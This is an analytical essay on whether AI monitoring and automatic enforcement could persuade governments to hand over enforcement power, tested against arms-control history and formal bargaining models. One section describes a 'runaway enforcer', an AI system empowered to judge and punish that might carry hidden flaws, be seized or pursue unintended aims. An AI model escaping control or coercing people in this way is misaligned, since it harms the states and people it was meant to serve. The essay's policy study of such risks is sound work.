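# Would AI Verification and Automatic Enforcement Persuade States to Give Up Enforcement Power?

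## What states have refused to hand over, and what AI is supposed to change

Many international agreements on weapons and dangerous technologies include some way to check compliance, such as satellites, declarations or site inspections, but hardly any give an outside body the power to punish a government that breaks the agreement. Since 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for an international atomic authority whose punishments no great power could veto, governments have mostly rejected such proposals or removed the power to punish from them.

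The older agreements are now in poor shape. By April 2026, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arms had expired with nothing to replace it, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), a handbook from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). Researchers have begun to draft treaties that would limit AI, but they face the old difficulty. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a state may refuse to hold back its own AI programme if it cannot trust its rivals to hold back theirs. AI could also help enforce a treaty, whether on AI or on anything else. AI systems could watch for cheating and assess the evidence, and some writers would have them carry out the punishment too. The question is whether governments that refused to give this power to other people would give it to AI.

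### From a violation to a penalty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban large AI training runs, the computations that set a model's internal parameters. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt the race towards AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. The draft treaty prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), which is less than the roughly 4 × 10^24 used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It also requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip, to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to reach the limit, so a cheat would need a much larger cluster. Suppose a member state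 starts a permitted run in a declared data centre with 10,000 H100s and lets it continue past the limit.

Four things have to happen before that state faces consequences. Someone has to observe the run, through chip logs, power readings or a visit. Someone has to judge whether what they saw breaks the treaty, which may not be obvious, because the operator may claim that there were two smaller runs, or that the chips were serving customers and not training anything. Someone has to decide on a response, and someone has to carry it out, for example by cutting off chip exports or disabling the data centre.

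The usual arms control terms correspond only roughly to these steps. Monitoring, the first step, is collecting information about what a state is doing. Verification is judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether the state is keeping the agreement. Ifft makes this distinction in *Witness for the Prosecution* and complains that popular usage blurs it. Official usage blurs it too, since the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research counts both the gathering and the judging as verification in *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003). Enforcement power is the authority and the means to impose a penalty on a violator without its consent, and it covers both deciding and acting. Automatic enforcement means a penalty that follows a finding of violation without a fresh political decision. The parties take the third step, deciding, only once, when they sign the agreement.

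These steps are worth separating because success at one does not carry over to the next. Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, that the risk of detection alone will probably not deter a government, which must also fear that the consequences of cheating will outweigh the gains. Even perfect detection may therefore fail to deter anyone if violations have no consequences.

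Governments usually hand an outside body the first step and sometimes part of the second. The American and Russian nuclear treaties did not go that far. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes how each side monitored the other through data exchanges and its own satellites and inspection teams, then decided for itself whether the other was complying. No independent organisation collected data, settled disputes or enforced the treaties. Ifft, who helped to run the American inspection agency, explains that even an inspection team in the field could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation".

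Multilateral treaties delegate more of the observing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have permanent technical staffs who inspect sites. Judging is left to a board or conference of governments, and the treaties provide little for the last two steps. UNIDIR's handbook tabulates the major multilateral arms control treaties from 1925 to 1997. Of its fourteen entries, five have no enforcement provision and three more offer only referral to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's powers are among the stronger ones. Its governing board can suspend technical assistance, demand its equipment back and withdraw membership privileges. These are real penalties, but they only take away what the agency itself supplies, so a government that no longer wants the help loses little. Anything harsher is left to governments. According to the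 handbook, compliance systems "supplement and support political decision-making but do not replace it".

The draft AI treaty follows this pattern even though its preamble refers to "the deaths of all people". A technical body monitors chips and training runs, but its decisions can be vetoed by an Executive Council, which at first includes only the United States and China. If a state cheats, the other members respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and with stronger measures if they choose to.

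### Why governments have refused

States are reluctant partly because they distrust the people who would judge compliance. Some treaties let a government reject individual inspectors or whole nationalities. Even honest inspectors work from partial evidence, because national intelligence services hold much of the best information and will not share it for fear of exposing their sources. Ifft concludes that an international body may know enough to say that a state is in breach, but should be careful about certifying that a state complies. A government therefore has reason to fear both a false accusation against itself and a mistaken finding that a cheating rival complies. Such a rival may also spend heavily to avoid detection, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks.

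States also fear espionage, and this fear grows with the inspectors' competence. Anyone who looks closely enough to confirm that a factory makes no weapons will also learn secrets that a rival could use, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Treaties reduce it through managed access, which may let the host cover unrelated equipment or switch off certain computers during a visit. The problem is harder in AI data centres because permitted and forbidden work can run on the same chips. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a monitor confirming the size of a training run could also learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do national-security work. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan.

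The strongest states also resist giving up enforcement power because they expect to be exempt from enforcement. The veto of the five permanent members of the Security Council formalizes this great-power exemption, but a violator can also escape enforcement without a vote when nobody is willing to confront it. Distrust and espionage are fears that enforcement will go wrong, while this is an objection to enforcement that works. Each great power wants the exemption for itself but fears that the others will use it. Koplow (2016), in *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat*, a law professor's case for enforcement bodies without a veto, argues that nuclear powers could not safely disarm unless they were sure that no single permanent member could block action against a cheat.

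### The case for automation

The optimistic argument takes the four steps in order, starting with observation, which is expensive today largely because it relies on people. UNIDIR noted in 2003 that sensors produced more data than skilled analysts could process, and that the United States, which had the best equipment in the world, struggled to use all of its data in time. AI systems could read satellite images, power records and chip logs continuously and at low cost. They could also protect secrets better than a human inspector, who can't forget what they see on site. Arms control has a modest precedent for this. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could X-ray a missile canister at a resolution high enough to identify the type of missile but too low to show its design. A monitoring system for AI chips might similarly report only whether a run crossed the limit.

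Judging would then become more even-handed. Software can apply one rule to every state, and the parties can examine it before they sign, which they cannot do with an inspector's loyalties. The step of deciding would disappear, because the parties would have agreed beforehand what counts as a breach and what follows from it. After a finding, there would be no meeting at which a great power could protect itself or a friend. A government tempted to cheat would also know the penalty in advance, which is the condition Ikle set for deterrence.

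The case also rests on speed, which older arms control rarely had to deal with. The 10,000 chips in the example would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours at full speed, or a little over two days at half speed. Governments seldom agree on sanctions that fast. A trained model is also a file that its owner can copy, so detecting the run afterwards provides, in Daley's phrase, "information, not a warning". He wants continuous checking during training and graduated consequences built into the design from the start, though he does not call for an AI with the power to punish.

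If all of this worked, each of the old reasons for refusing would lose its force. This is a serious argument, but it relies on the technology to do two different things. Distrust of inspectors and fear of espionage are problems with how compliance is observed and judged, and better machines might plausibly help there. Great-power exemption is a problem with deciding whether to punish, which better sensors can't address. Only fixing the penalty in advance addresses it, and that part of the plan raises other worries.

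### What automation might add

One concern is that enforcement may be irreversible. A chip shipment suspended by mistake can resume the following week, but a penalty that wrecks a data centre on a mistaken finding does harm that nobody can repair. The whole arrangement may also be irreversible, depending on its exit clause, the treaty term that lets a party withdraw, suspend or renegotiate. The American and Russian treaties let either party leave as a last resort. An enforcer hardly binds a state that can dismiss it at will, but if the state can never dismiss it, the result is lock-in, an arrangement that even its creators can no longer change. Koplow considers a legal version of this problem when he asks whether a state can irrevocably consent, in advance, to the use of force against itself. He calls the legality of his veto-free bodies "a close case" but concludes that they are legal.

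Another is the loss of political discretion, a government's freedom to decide case by case whether and how to respond. Discretion often lets violators escape, but governments also use it to let trivial breaches go. Ifft sorts violations into technical or unintentional ones, such as late paperwork or an officer's mistake; ones with little substance that become politically important anyway; and ones of military significance. He says the technical kind is so common that a zero-tolerance policy would catch many countries, including the United States. Treaty drafters can write some of these distinctions into a rule, but it is much less clear whether they can foresee enough of them. A response that is correct under the rule might still make a crisis worse.

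The last is an enforcer that escapes control. An AI enforcer is an AI system authorised both to judge violations and to carry out the penalty. It might have a flaw that nobody found in testing, a hostile state might seize it, or it might pursue aims that its makers never intended. The danger grows with its usefulness, because an enforcer strong enough to coerce a great power is strong enough to coerce everyone else. People would have to be able to trust an AI enforcer with that kind of capability, and Scher and colleagues want stricter limits on AI than almost anyone because they think today's training methods do not produce agents that can be trusted with it.

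The table shows which of the four steps each of the six reasons affects. "Main" marks the step a reason affects most, and "also" marks any other step it affects.

| Reason for refusal | Observe | Judge | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of inspectors (old) | also | main | | |
| Fear of espionage (old) | main | | | |
| Great-power exemption (old) | | | main | also |
| Irreversibility (new) | | | also | main |
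| Loss of political discretion (new) | | | main | |
| Runaway enforcer (new) | | also | | main |

The new reasons are mostly on the right, in the two steps that governments have kept for themselves. A plan that used AI only to observe and judge would avoid most of them, but it would not change great-power exemption.

### Removed, reduced or moved

To test a claim that technology "solves" one of these problems, we can ask whether it removes, reduces or moves a state's reason for refusing. It removes the reason if a government could assume the worst about its rivals and still have no ground for refusing on that point. It reduces the reason if the same worry remains at the same step but is measurably smaller, for example because each inspection exposes fewer secrets or the rate of false accusations is lower. It moves the reason if the worry disappears in one place and appears in another.

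AI can appear to remove an obstacle when it has only moved it. If software replaces the inspectors, a government may stop worrying about their loyalties and start worrying about who wrote the software, who made the chips and who installs the updates. If a data centre sends out a few figures instead of admitting visitors, the espionage risk may remain because, as Daley warns, a rival can store the figures and study them later with better AI. If no council votes on penalties, great powers can still bargain for their exemption earlier, when the parties choose the threshold or decide who may switch the system off.

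Moving the dispute can still be an improvement, since arguing over a threshold before anyone has crossed it is probably easier than arguing over whether to punish a nuclear power that has. The remaining worry doesn't have to be zero, because no treaty has ever had perfect verification. How much worry is acceptable is a political judgement, as Daley insists, and Washington and Beijing will judge it differently. All of this applies only to governments that want the agreement. A government that expects to win the race and keep its lead can refuse without any of the six reasons.

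## What past refusals were about: evidence from the historical record

We can test how far poor information explains past refusals by imagining that both sides had trusted a sensor that caught every violation, never raised a false alarm and revealed nothing else about the country it watched. No AI system is likely to be that good, so the test favors the case for automation. If an agreement would have failed even with such a sensor, poor information was not the obstacle. Most of the cases below are less clear, because governments usually had several reasons for refusing and a sensor would have dealt with only some of them.

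### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, offered on its behalf to give them up under certain conditions. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and would license and inspect the rest. A state that built a bomb, separated the material for one or seized one of the authority's plants would face penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible". The five permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto on this subject. This came close to automatic enforcement, although the Council would still have had to decide how to respond.

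The technical half of the plan aimed for something like the perfect sensor. According to a 1972 study for Congress on govinfo, the US government's document archive, it came from a board of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants distrusted inspection because peaceful and military atomic work share most of their steps, so an inspector would have to guess what a plant's owner intended. They proposed that no nation be allowed to carry out the dangerous steps itself. A government caught running its own plutonium reactor would then be in breach, whatever it meant to do with the plutonium.

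The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also relied on "denaturing", or contaminating reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb, which nobody had shown to work 25 years later. Still, a UN committee of scientists concluded in autumn 1946 that nothing in the known facts made effective control technically impossible. The Soviet member complained that the committee's information, most of which came from the United States, was incomplete, but the negotiations broke down over other issues.

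One of them was the veto. Baruch estimated that a country which seized one of the authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months, perhaps sooner, and that this left no time for a long debate. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. The consultants saw their plan as a way to warn other countries of a violation, giving them about a year to go to war with the violator, and they argued that absolute security was unattainable. They and the committee that supervised them unanimously opposed writing penalties into the plan, but Baruch went to Truman and got his approval.

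Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, rejected the loss of the veto five days after the speech. Other delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic", according to *Faces to the Sun*, Time's report on the speech.

Soviet records show that Moscow gave some ground on monitoring but none on the veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on documents from Stalin's personal files. In November 1946 his foreign minister, Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. Stalin approved a new point that called for permanent control with "special inspection bodies", but it put them within the Security Council system, where Moscow had its veto. In 1947 the Soviet Union also proposed that the control authority make its inspection decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The Americans did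 not explore what that meant. The govinfo study blames Baruch's inflexibility, but it also reports that he had resigned at the turn of the year, so his successors must have held to his line.

The Soviet offers on inspection were still limited. Moscow would accept visits at set intervals but no resident inspectors, and it offered almost nothing on hidden sites. Gromyko said the proposed inspections were incompatible with sovereignty. Soviet leaders may also have feared that foreigners would see how weak the war had left the country. That fear is an early form of the transparency-security trade-off, and a sensor that revealed only violations would have eased it.

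A sensor would have done less to settle the dispute over who should disarm first. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working, and it named no date. The Soviet draft wanted every bomb destroyed within three months of an agreement, with controls to follow. Baruch's December text, which Gromyko (1946) cabled to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, let the commission decide when each stage of the transition was complete, and the Soviet Union could usually count on only two of its twelve votes, including its own. A perfect sensor could have assured Washington that nobody was secretly building a bomb while the United States dismantled its own. But Washington also wanted its bombs as a counterweight to the Soviet army. It already knew that army had stayed large while American forces went home, so a sensor would not have removed this reason to keep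 the bombs.

On 30 December the commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reviews these years and finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. That support did not include the Soviet Union, which could block the plan in the Security Council. The plan was "a dead letter by early 1947", according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information.

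Agreement would also have required Stalin to stop work on his own bomb, which he had made a crash programme in August 1945. Gromyko later wrote that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and that Stalin expected Truman to keep his. Gromyko was writing forty years afterwards, but his account fits what Stalin did. A government in that position has even more reason to refuse an agreement if perfect sensors would detect its bomb work.

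The govinfo study does raise the possibility that Washington would have approached the talks differently had it known how hard the Soviets were working on a bomb. General Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, guessed that the Soviets would need 20 years, while two of the government's scientific advisers said three or four. The first Soviet test came in 1949. Better information might plausibly have changed the American offer, but it is hard to think of an offer that would have made Stalin stop.

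### The veto and the army that never came

A year before Baruch's speech, the Americans had wanted the veto themselves. Article 27 of the UN Charter, signed in 1945, requires all five permanent members to agree to any Security Council decision on substance. A country that is party to a dispute must abstain from decisions on its peaceful settlement, but not from decisions on sanctions or military force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

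American experts had spent a long time looking for a formula that would let the Council override at least one permanent member. They failed because the administration would not let anyone send American troops into a future conflict without American consent, and it assumed that Congress would not either.

Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, members promised to make armed forces available to the Security Council through special agreements, which they were to negotiate as soon as possible. In 1946 and 1947, the military chiefs of the five permanent members tried and failed to agree on the principles. The Soviet Union wanted each of the five to contribute equal forces, while the others preferred contributions that differed in kind but were comparable overall. They also disagreed about where to station the troops. No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement, so when the Council has wanted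 force, it has had to authorise willing governments to use their own forces.

None of the parties to these arguments lacked information. Even if a perfect sensor had shown the Security Council who had attacked whom, the Council would still have had no army, and any of five members could still have blocked the use of force. An AI enforcer would also need what governments withheld here, which was the power to make decisions that the strongest states cannot stop and the physical means to carry them out.

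### Testing the sensor: 1963 to 2023

The dispute over a nuclear test ban is the best evidence for the view that a lack of information was the obstacle. In early 1963 Washington and Moscow both said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits a year, and Washington asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

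A seismograph that could always tell a bomb from an earthquake would have removed the need for visits, the argument over how many there should be, and the Soviet worry about spying. Yet neither side's number came from a technical expert. Daley treats both as political judgements, and some of the technical doubt was useful to people who opposed a ban. An explosion in a large enough underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal, an effect called decoupling. Cheating this way was a real possibility, but American opponents of a ban could assume the version easiest to carry out and treat any remaining chance of cheating as disqualifying. After 1963 both governments conducted hundreds of tests underground, so they evidently valued testing for its own sake.

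The sensors did improve, so we can check this guess against later events. An international group of scientists spent two decades working out how to monitor a test ban, and negotiators used much of that work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty's monitoring network has 337 planned facilities (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). They detect vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. The network was only partly built in 2006, but it still detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield below one kiloton.

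The treaty has not entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear reactors or research programmes in the 1990s, and several of the most important have refused. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, short of the 67 needed for ratification.

Some senators who voted against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 said that its monitoring network could not reliably detect very small or decoupled tests, an objection that a perfect sensor would have answered. Others said that the United States could not be sure its own warheads would stay safe and reliable without testing, since the computer simulations meant to replace it were unproven. Even complete knowledge of other countries' activities would not have settled that concern. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported earlier arms treaties, also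 objected that the treaty could do almost nothing to a violator even after a test was detected. The vote split almost entirely along party lines, some months after Republicans had tried to remove President Clinton from office, so the stated reasons may not fully explain it.

In 2012 a committee of the US National Academies found that seismic monitoring had improved substantially over the previous decade, but the Senate did not take up the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty again. India had refused to sign for a different reason. It objected that the existing nuclear powers would keep their arsenals with no date for giving them up. The Soviet Union had made much the same complaint in 1946.

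Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Putin said the aim was to mirror the position of the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia did not complain about the accuracy of the monitoring network, and it said it would keep hosting its stations. Its withdrawal left the treaty nine short of the 44 ratifications required for it to enter into force.

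This is far from a clean experiment, because the Cold War ended between 1963 and 1996, and both testing technology and the number of nuclear states changed too. Monitoring may also have helped in a way that ratification counts don't measure, by making an informal halt easier to keep. From 1999 to Russia's withdrawal, only North Korea is known to have tested. But better sensors did not produce a binding treaty, even though this treaty would have required states to give up very little enforcement power.

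### Iraq and the inspectors who worked for somebody else

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its expert staff, and some also gave it intelligence and equipment.

Iraqi officials had long accused the inspectors of spying. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to listen to Iraqi military communications, and that it had hidden some of this work from UNSCOM. The intercepts could help a government that wanted to bomb or overthrow the Iraqi leadership, a use well beyond UNSCOM's task. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. Its inspectors were UN employees, whom the Charter forbids to take instructions from any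 government. Iraq still kept them out until November 2002, when it faced the threat of invasion.

This sensor was biased, so a neutral one would have removed a justified complaint. But Iraq had another complaint. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that Washington did not accept that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. If compliance would not lift sanctions, Iraq had little to gain from a device that proved compliance. A neutral sensor might have mattered more to everyone else. Iraq turned out to have destroyed its chemical stocks in the early 1990s, and a record that all sides trusted would have weakened the public argument for the 2003 war. However, the invasion went ahead even though UNMOVIC's inspectors had found no stockpiles in the months before it.

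### Who inspects whom

UNMOVIC's staffing rule is based on the assumption that international civil servants are easier to trust than officials on loan. But when two rival states deal only with each other, they have nearly always preferred their own people. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) uses a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to count who does the checking under 99 verification mechanisms in 31 past arms control agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In multilateral agreements, they did so in 53 per cent, and the rest were assigned to a body that the treaty created or to an existing outside organisation.

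The count deserves some caution. Four alumni of a youth disarmament forum produced it during a two-day research sprint in April 2026. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the same database at the same event, report the same 99 mechanisms but a different number of treaties, 33. The count is of mechanisms, so an agreement with several kinds of inspection counts several times. Chennery and colleagues call the number of parties the "dominant predictor" of who inspects, but their charts compare only two or three variables at a time and cannot show that. The database covers only agreements that states made between 1959 and 2015, so it omits the Baruch Plan and other refusals.

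The gap between 95 and 53 per cent is too wide for most of these caveats to explain. It may reflect distrust of outsiders, or it may exist because two governments can easily inspect each other whereas a hundred cannot, which is the explanation Andersson Sundén and colleagues give. Either way, a shared AI monitor for an agreement between Washington and Beijing would have few precedents, and each side would probably want to run its own.

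Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight or nine times the rate of party-on-party inspectors. Many governments have therefore already accepted machines that watch them on behalf of an international body. The database does not cover punishment.

### Powers that nobody used

Some treaties give an international body the right to inspect places a state would rather keep closed. In 1992 the IAEA took samples at North Korea's nuclear site at Yongbyon, and their chemistry did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. American satellite images showed what looked like two hidden waste sites. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection, which can cover places a state has not declared. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

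The agency's board declared North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and the Council's resolution in May only invited North Korea to reconsider. (The 2015 Iran nuclear deal avoided this kind of block by letting old sanctions return unless the Council voted to stop them.) North Korea suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States, and a 1994 deal froze its reactors but postponed the question of the missing plutonium for years.

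The monitoring in this case worked well. A perfect sensor would have given governments an exact figure instead of a strong suspicion, but they would still have had to decide whether to risk a war on the Korean peninsula. They chose to postpone that decision knowing that North Korea was probably hiding something, though an exact figure might have made it harder to postpone.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members an even stronger power. Any member may demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, which the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member has ever demanded one, even after investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons while a member. Andersson Sundén and colleagues claim that members don't demand these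 inspections when a great power protects the violator. They cite no evidence, and although Russia's protection of Syria fits the claim, great-power protection doesn't explain why nobody has challenged less protected states. Members may also hold back because an accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, turn out to be wrong, or face a retaliatory demand to inspect its own sites.

They propose that in an AI treaty unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to risk embarrassment by accusing another. This is the most promising use of automation that the historical cases suggest, and it needs no AI enforcer because the only automatic consequence is an inspection.

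In "After Detection, What?" (Foreign Affairs, 1961), Ikle complained that the arms control debate was almost entirely about catching violations. He expected that governments would often do very little about the violations they caught. A violator can dispute the evidence or claim that the other side broke the agreement first. The injured government may want to play the violation down, because a serious response means spending money on new weapons, alarming the public and admitting that its policy has failed. He had the 1930s in mind, when Britain and France knew that Germany was rearming and did not stop it.

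Ikle's argument is also the best historical case for automatic penalties, since they would not depend on the injured government's resolve after a violation. But the reluctance he described would also be present when the treaty is signed, because a government that does not want to bear the burdens of punishing a violator may not want to commit to them in advance.

### Verdict by case

| Case | Was information the obstacle? | What a perfect sensor would have left |
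|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Part of it, and not the decisive part | The veto, the order of disarmament, Stalin's wish for a bomb |
| Articles 27 and 43 | No | Refusal to let others command national forces |
| Test ban, 1963 | Part of it, probably the largest | Both sides' wish to go on testing |
| Test-ban treaty since 1996 | Part of it | Doubts about untested warheads, rivalry between nuclear states |
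| UNSCOM in Iraq | Part of it | Sanctions that compliance might not have lifted |
| North Korea, 1993 | No | No agreed response |
| Challenge inspections | Part of it | Fear of retaliation, great-power patrons |

These judgements concern things that did not happen, so nobody can check them. The evidence on motives is also uneven, because American officials left extensive records and the Soviet files are patchy. Public reasons can mislead too. A senator who cites the limits of seismology may have made up his mind on other grounds, while a government that talks about sovereignty may really fear being cheated.

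Better monitoring would also have changed more than one thing about past negotiations. If the United States had known in 1946 how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb, it might have made a different offer, and Stalin might have reacted differently to a country that could see everything he did.

These cases probably also understate the value of information, because nearly all of them are refusals or failures. Better sensors made possible the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which limited missile launchers largely because satellites could count them but not warheads.

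## When better monitoring helps agreement and when it does not: formal models

Better sensors helped to produce the 1972 missile agreement but have not brought the 1996 test-ban treaty into force. Political scientists have tried to explain such differences with formal models, in which they specify what each government wants and can observe, then work out when both would sign. The best-known model partly supports the optimistic case for AI, but it also shows how better monitoring can make agreement harder.

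### Enough access, but not too much

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, although rivals could in principle agree on whatever outcome an arms race would produce and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears secret cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this incomplete, because a state can always prove that it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect it.

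In the model, two states repeatedly divide something they both want. State A monitors state B, which may arm. In each period, A either offers B a share or takes a costly step, such as war, sanctions or building up its own forces. B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to invest secretly in arms. Under a deal, A offers B a better share than B could otherwise get, and B refrains from arming. If A catches B cheating, both states go back to what they would have done without a deal.

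The first requirement is that B must have more to lose than to gain by cheating. It depends on five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | The chance that B's arms effort succeeds in one period |
| k | What one period of that effort costs B |
| τ | The chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded |
| S | The surplus, or what the two states save between them by having a deal |
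| G | B's gain from being armed, compared with being caught and punished |

Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, B can be trusted to comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The most A can offer B for complying is the whole surplus. B loses that surplus if the effort succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons, or if the effort fails and A detects it. The right-hand side is B's expected gain from trying.

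Suppose, for illustration, that S is 10, λ is 0.1, k is 1 and G is 50. The right-hand side is then 4, and A needs only a one-in-three chance of detection. If G rises to 120, the right-hand side is 11, and even certain detection is not enough because B can lose at most 10. If A then gets reports twice as often, each period is half as long, so λ and k also halve. The right-hand side falls to 5.5, and a detection chance of about 53 per cent is enough. How often a monitor reports can therefore matter as much as how accurate it is, which favours AI systems that check continuously.

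The second requirement protects B. Access may reveal where B's forces are weak, which makes it more attractive for A to attack B or outbuild it. No split can keep both states in the deal if what A could get by exploiting its new knowledge, plus what B could get by shutting A out and arming, exceeds the total value of what they are dividing. More access raises the amount A could get.

A therefore needs a minimum level of access to deter cheating, and B can safely allow only up to a maximum. If A can already see enough with its own satellites and spies, a deal needs no access. Otherwise, a deal exists only if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum, which is the exact form of the transparency-security trade-off.

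If monitoring leaks nothing of military value, the ceiling disappears and a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat and even if the monitoring is imperfect. This is the strongest theoretical support for the claim that AI verification could make agreements possible. The result assumes that periods are short, so B can achieve little before A finds out. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that it also holds when both states can arm and inspect each other, but then a trade-off that is too severe for either one prevents a deal.

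Their historical evidence comes partly from the years between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships without inspections because a battleship under construction was hard to hide from spies and newspapers. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused them. One reason was that inspectors would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The French would have seen how little Britain could do to honour its guarantee of their security against Germany.

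The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that the limit on how much inspection states will accept can change. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own plants. The two sides agreed after negotiators cut back the inspections and found ways to hide the details of missiles that the treaty did not ban.

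Iraq is a harder case for the model. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspections thorough enough to clear it would have shown his enemies how to reach him. Coe and Vaynman are too confident in concluding that there would have been no war in 2003 without this trade-off, because in their model A rewards B for complying, whereas Washington had said that sanctions might stay even if Iraq complied.

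### A worked example

Coe and Vaynman measure openness by the chance of detection. Measuring access directly is easier for AI, because AI changes how much a monitor can learn from the same access. Access here runs from 0 for a closed site to 1 for complete freedom to inspect. The figures below are invented.

Suppose a state needs access of 0.6 at its rival's data centres before it will believe that the rival is complying, but the rival can safely tolerate only 0.4, so they cannot reach a deal. AI then gets better at recognising forbidden training runs, and the access needed falls to 0.3. If nothing else changed, the two could settle on any level between 0.3 and 0.4. But AI can also extract more military information from the same data, so the rival's tolerance falls to 0.25. The gap has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.05, but a deal is still impossible. The two sides then install a filter that restricts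 what leaves the site, which raises the rival's tolerance to 0.5 and lets them agree on any level between 0.3 and 0.5.

| Situation | Access needed | Access tolerated | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| AI improves detection only | 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes |
| AI also improves inference | 0.3 | 0.25 | No |
| A filter limits what leaves the site | 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes |

The better detection still helped, since a tolerance of 0.5 would have fallen short of the original need of 0.6. But an engineer who measured only detection would have wrongly expected a deal at the second row.

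Real governments don't publish such numbers, and Coe and Vaynman don't estimate them. Instead, they infer from official records whether policymakers thought the trade-off was mild or severe. Their theory can therefore be used to predict whether a new technology makes agreement more or less likely, but not whether the effect is large enough to change the outcome.

### Satellites, drones and AI as monitors

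Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, applies the theory to particular technologies. She asks whether a technology lets a state see more from outside, whether it helps a cheater hide, and whether it offers "demonstrable control". A technology offers this if the two sides can limit what it collects and the monitoring side can prove it has kept to the limit.

A host can fix a human inspector's route and confiscate the notes, but it can't stop the inspector from looking around. A mounted camera gives the host more control, because the parties can agree on its resolution and line of sight. It is hard to prove that a sophisticated device does no more than its owner claims, since the proof may reveal how the device works. An outdated tool that both sides understand may therefore be more acceptable than a more advanced one.

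| Technology | Seeing from outside | Demonstrable control | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | Much better | Hardly needed, as no access is involved | More likely |
| Drones | Better, with a risk of being shot down | Weak, as they can change course | More likely when used from outside, less likely as invited inspectors |
| 3D printing | Mixed | Strong, because its digital files record what was made | Mixed |
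| AI | Faster analysis, but unexpected failures | Very weak | Less likely |

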